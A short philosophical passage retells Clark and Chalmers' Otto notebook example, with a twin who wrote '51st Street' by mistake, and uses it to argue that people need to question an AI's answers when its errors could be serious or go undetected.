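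Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto who had mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook. He walked there, found no museum and could correct the entry. He didn't need to doubt the notebook beforehand, because the mistake did little harm and soon became obvious. When an AI's mistake could do serious harm, or might never be discovered, a person has to question the answer before acting on it, as they would with advice from somebody else.
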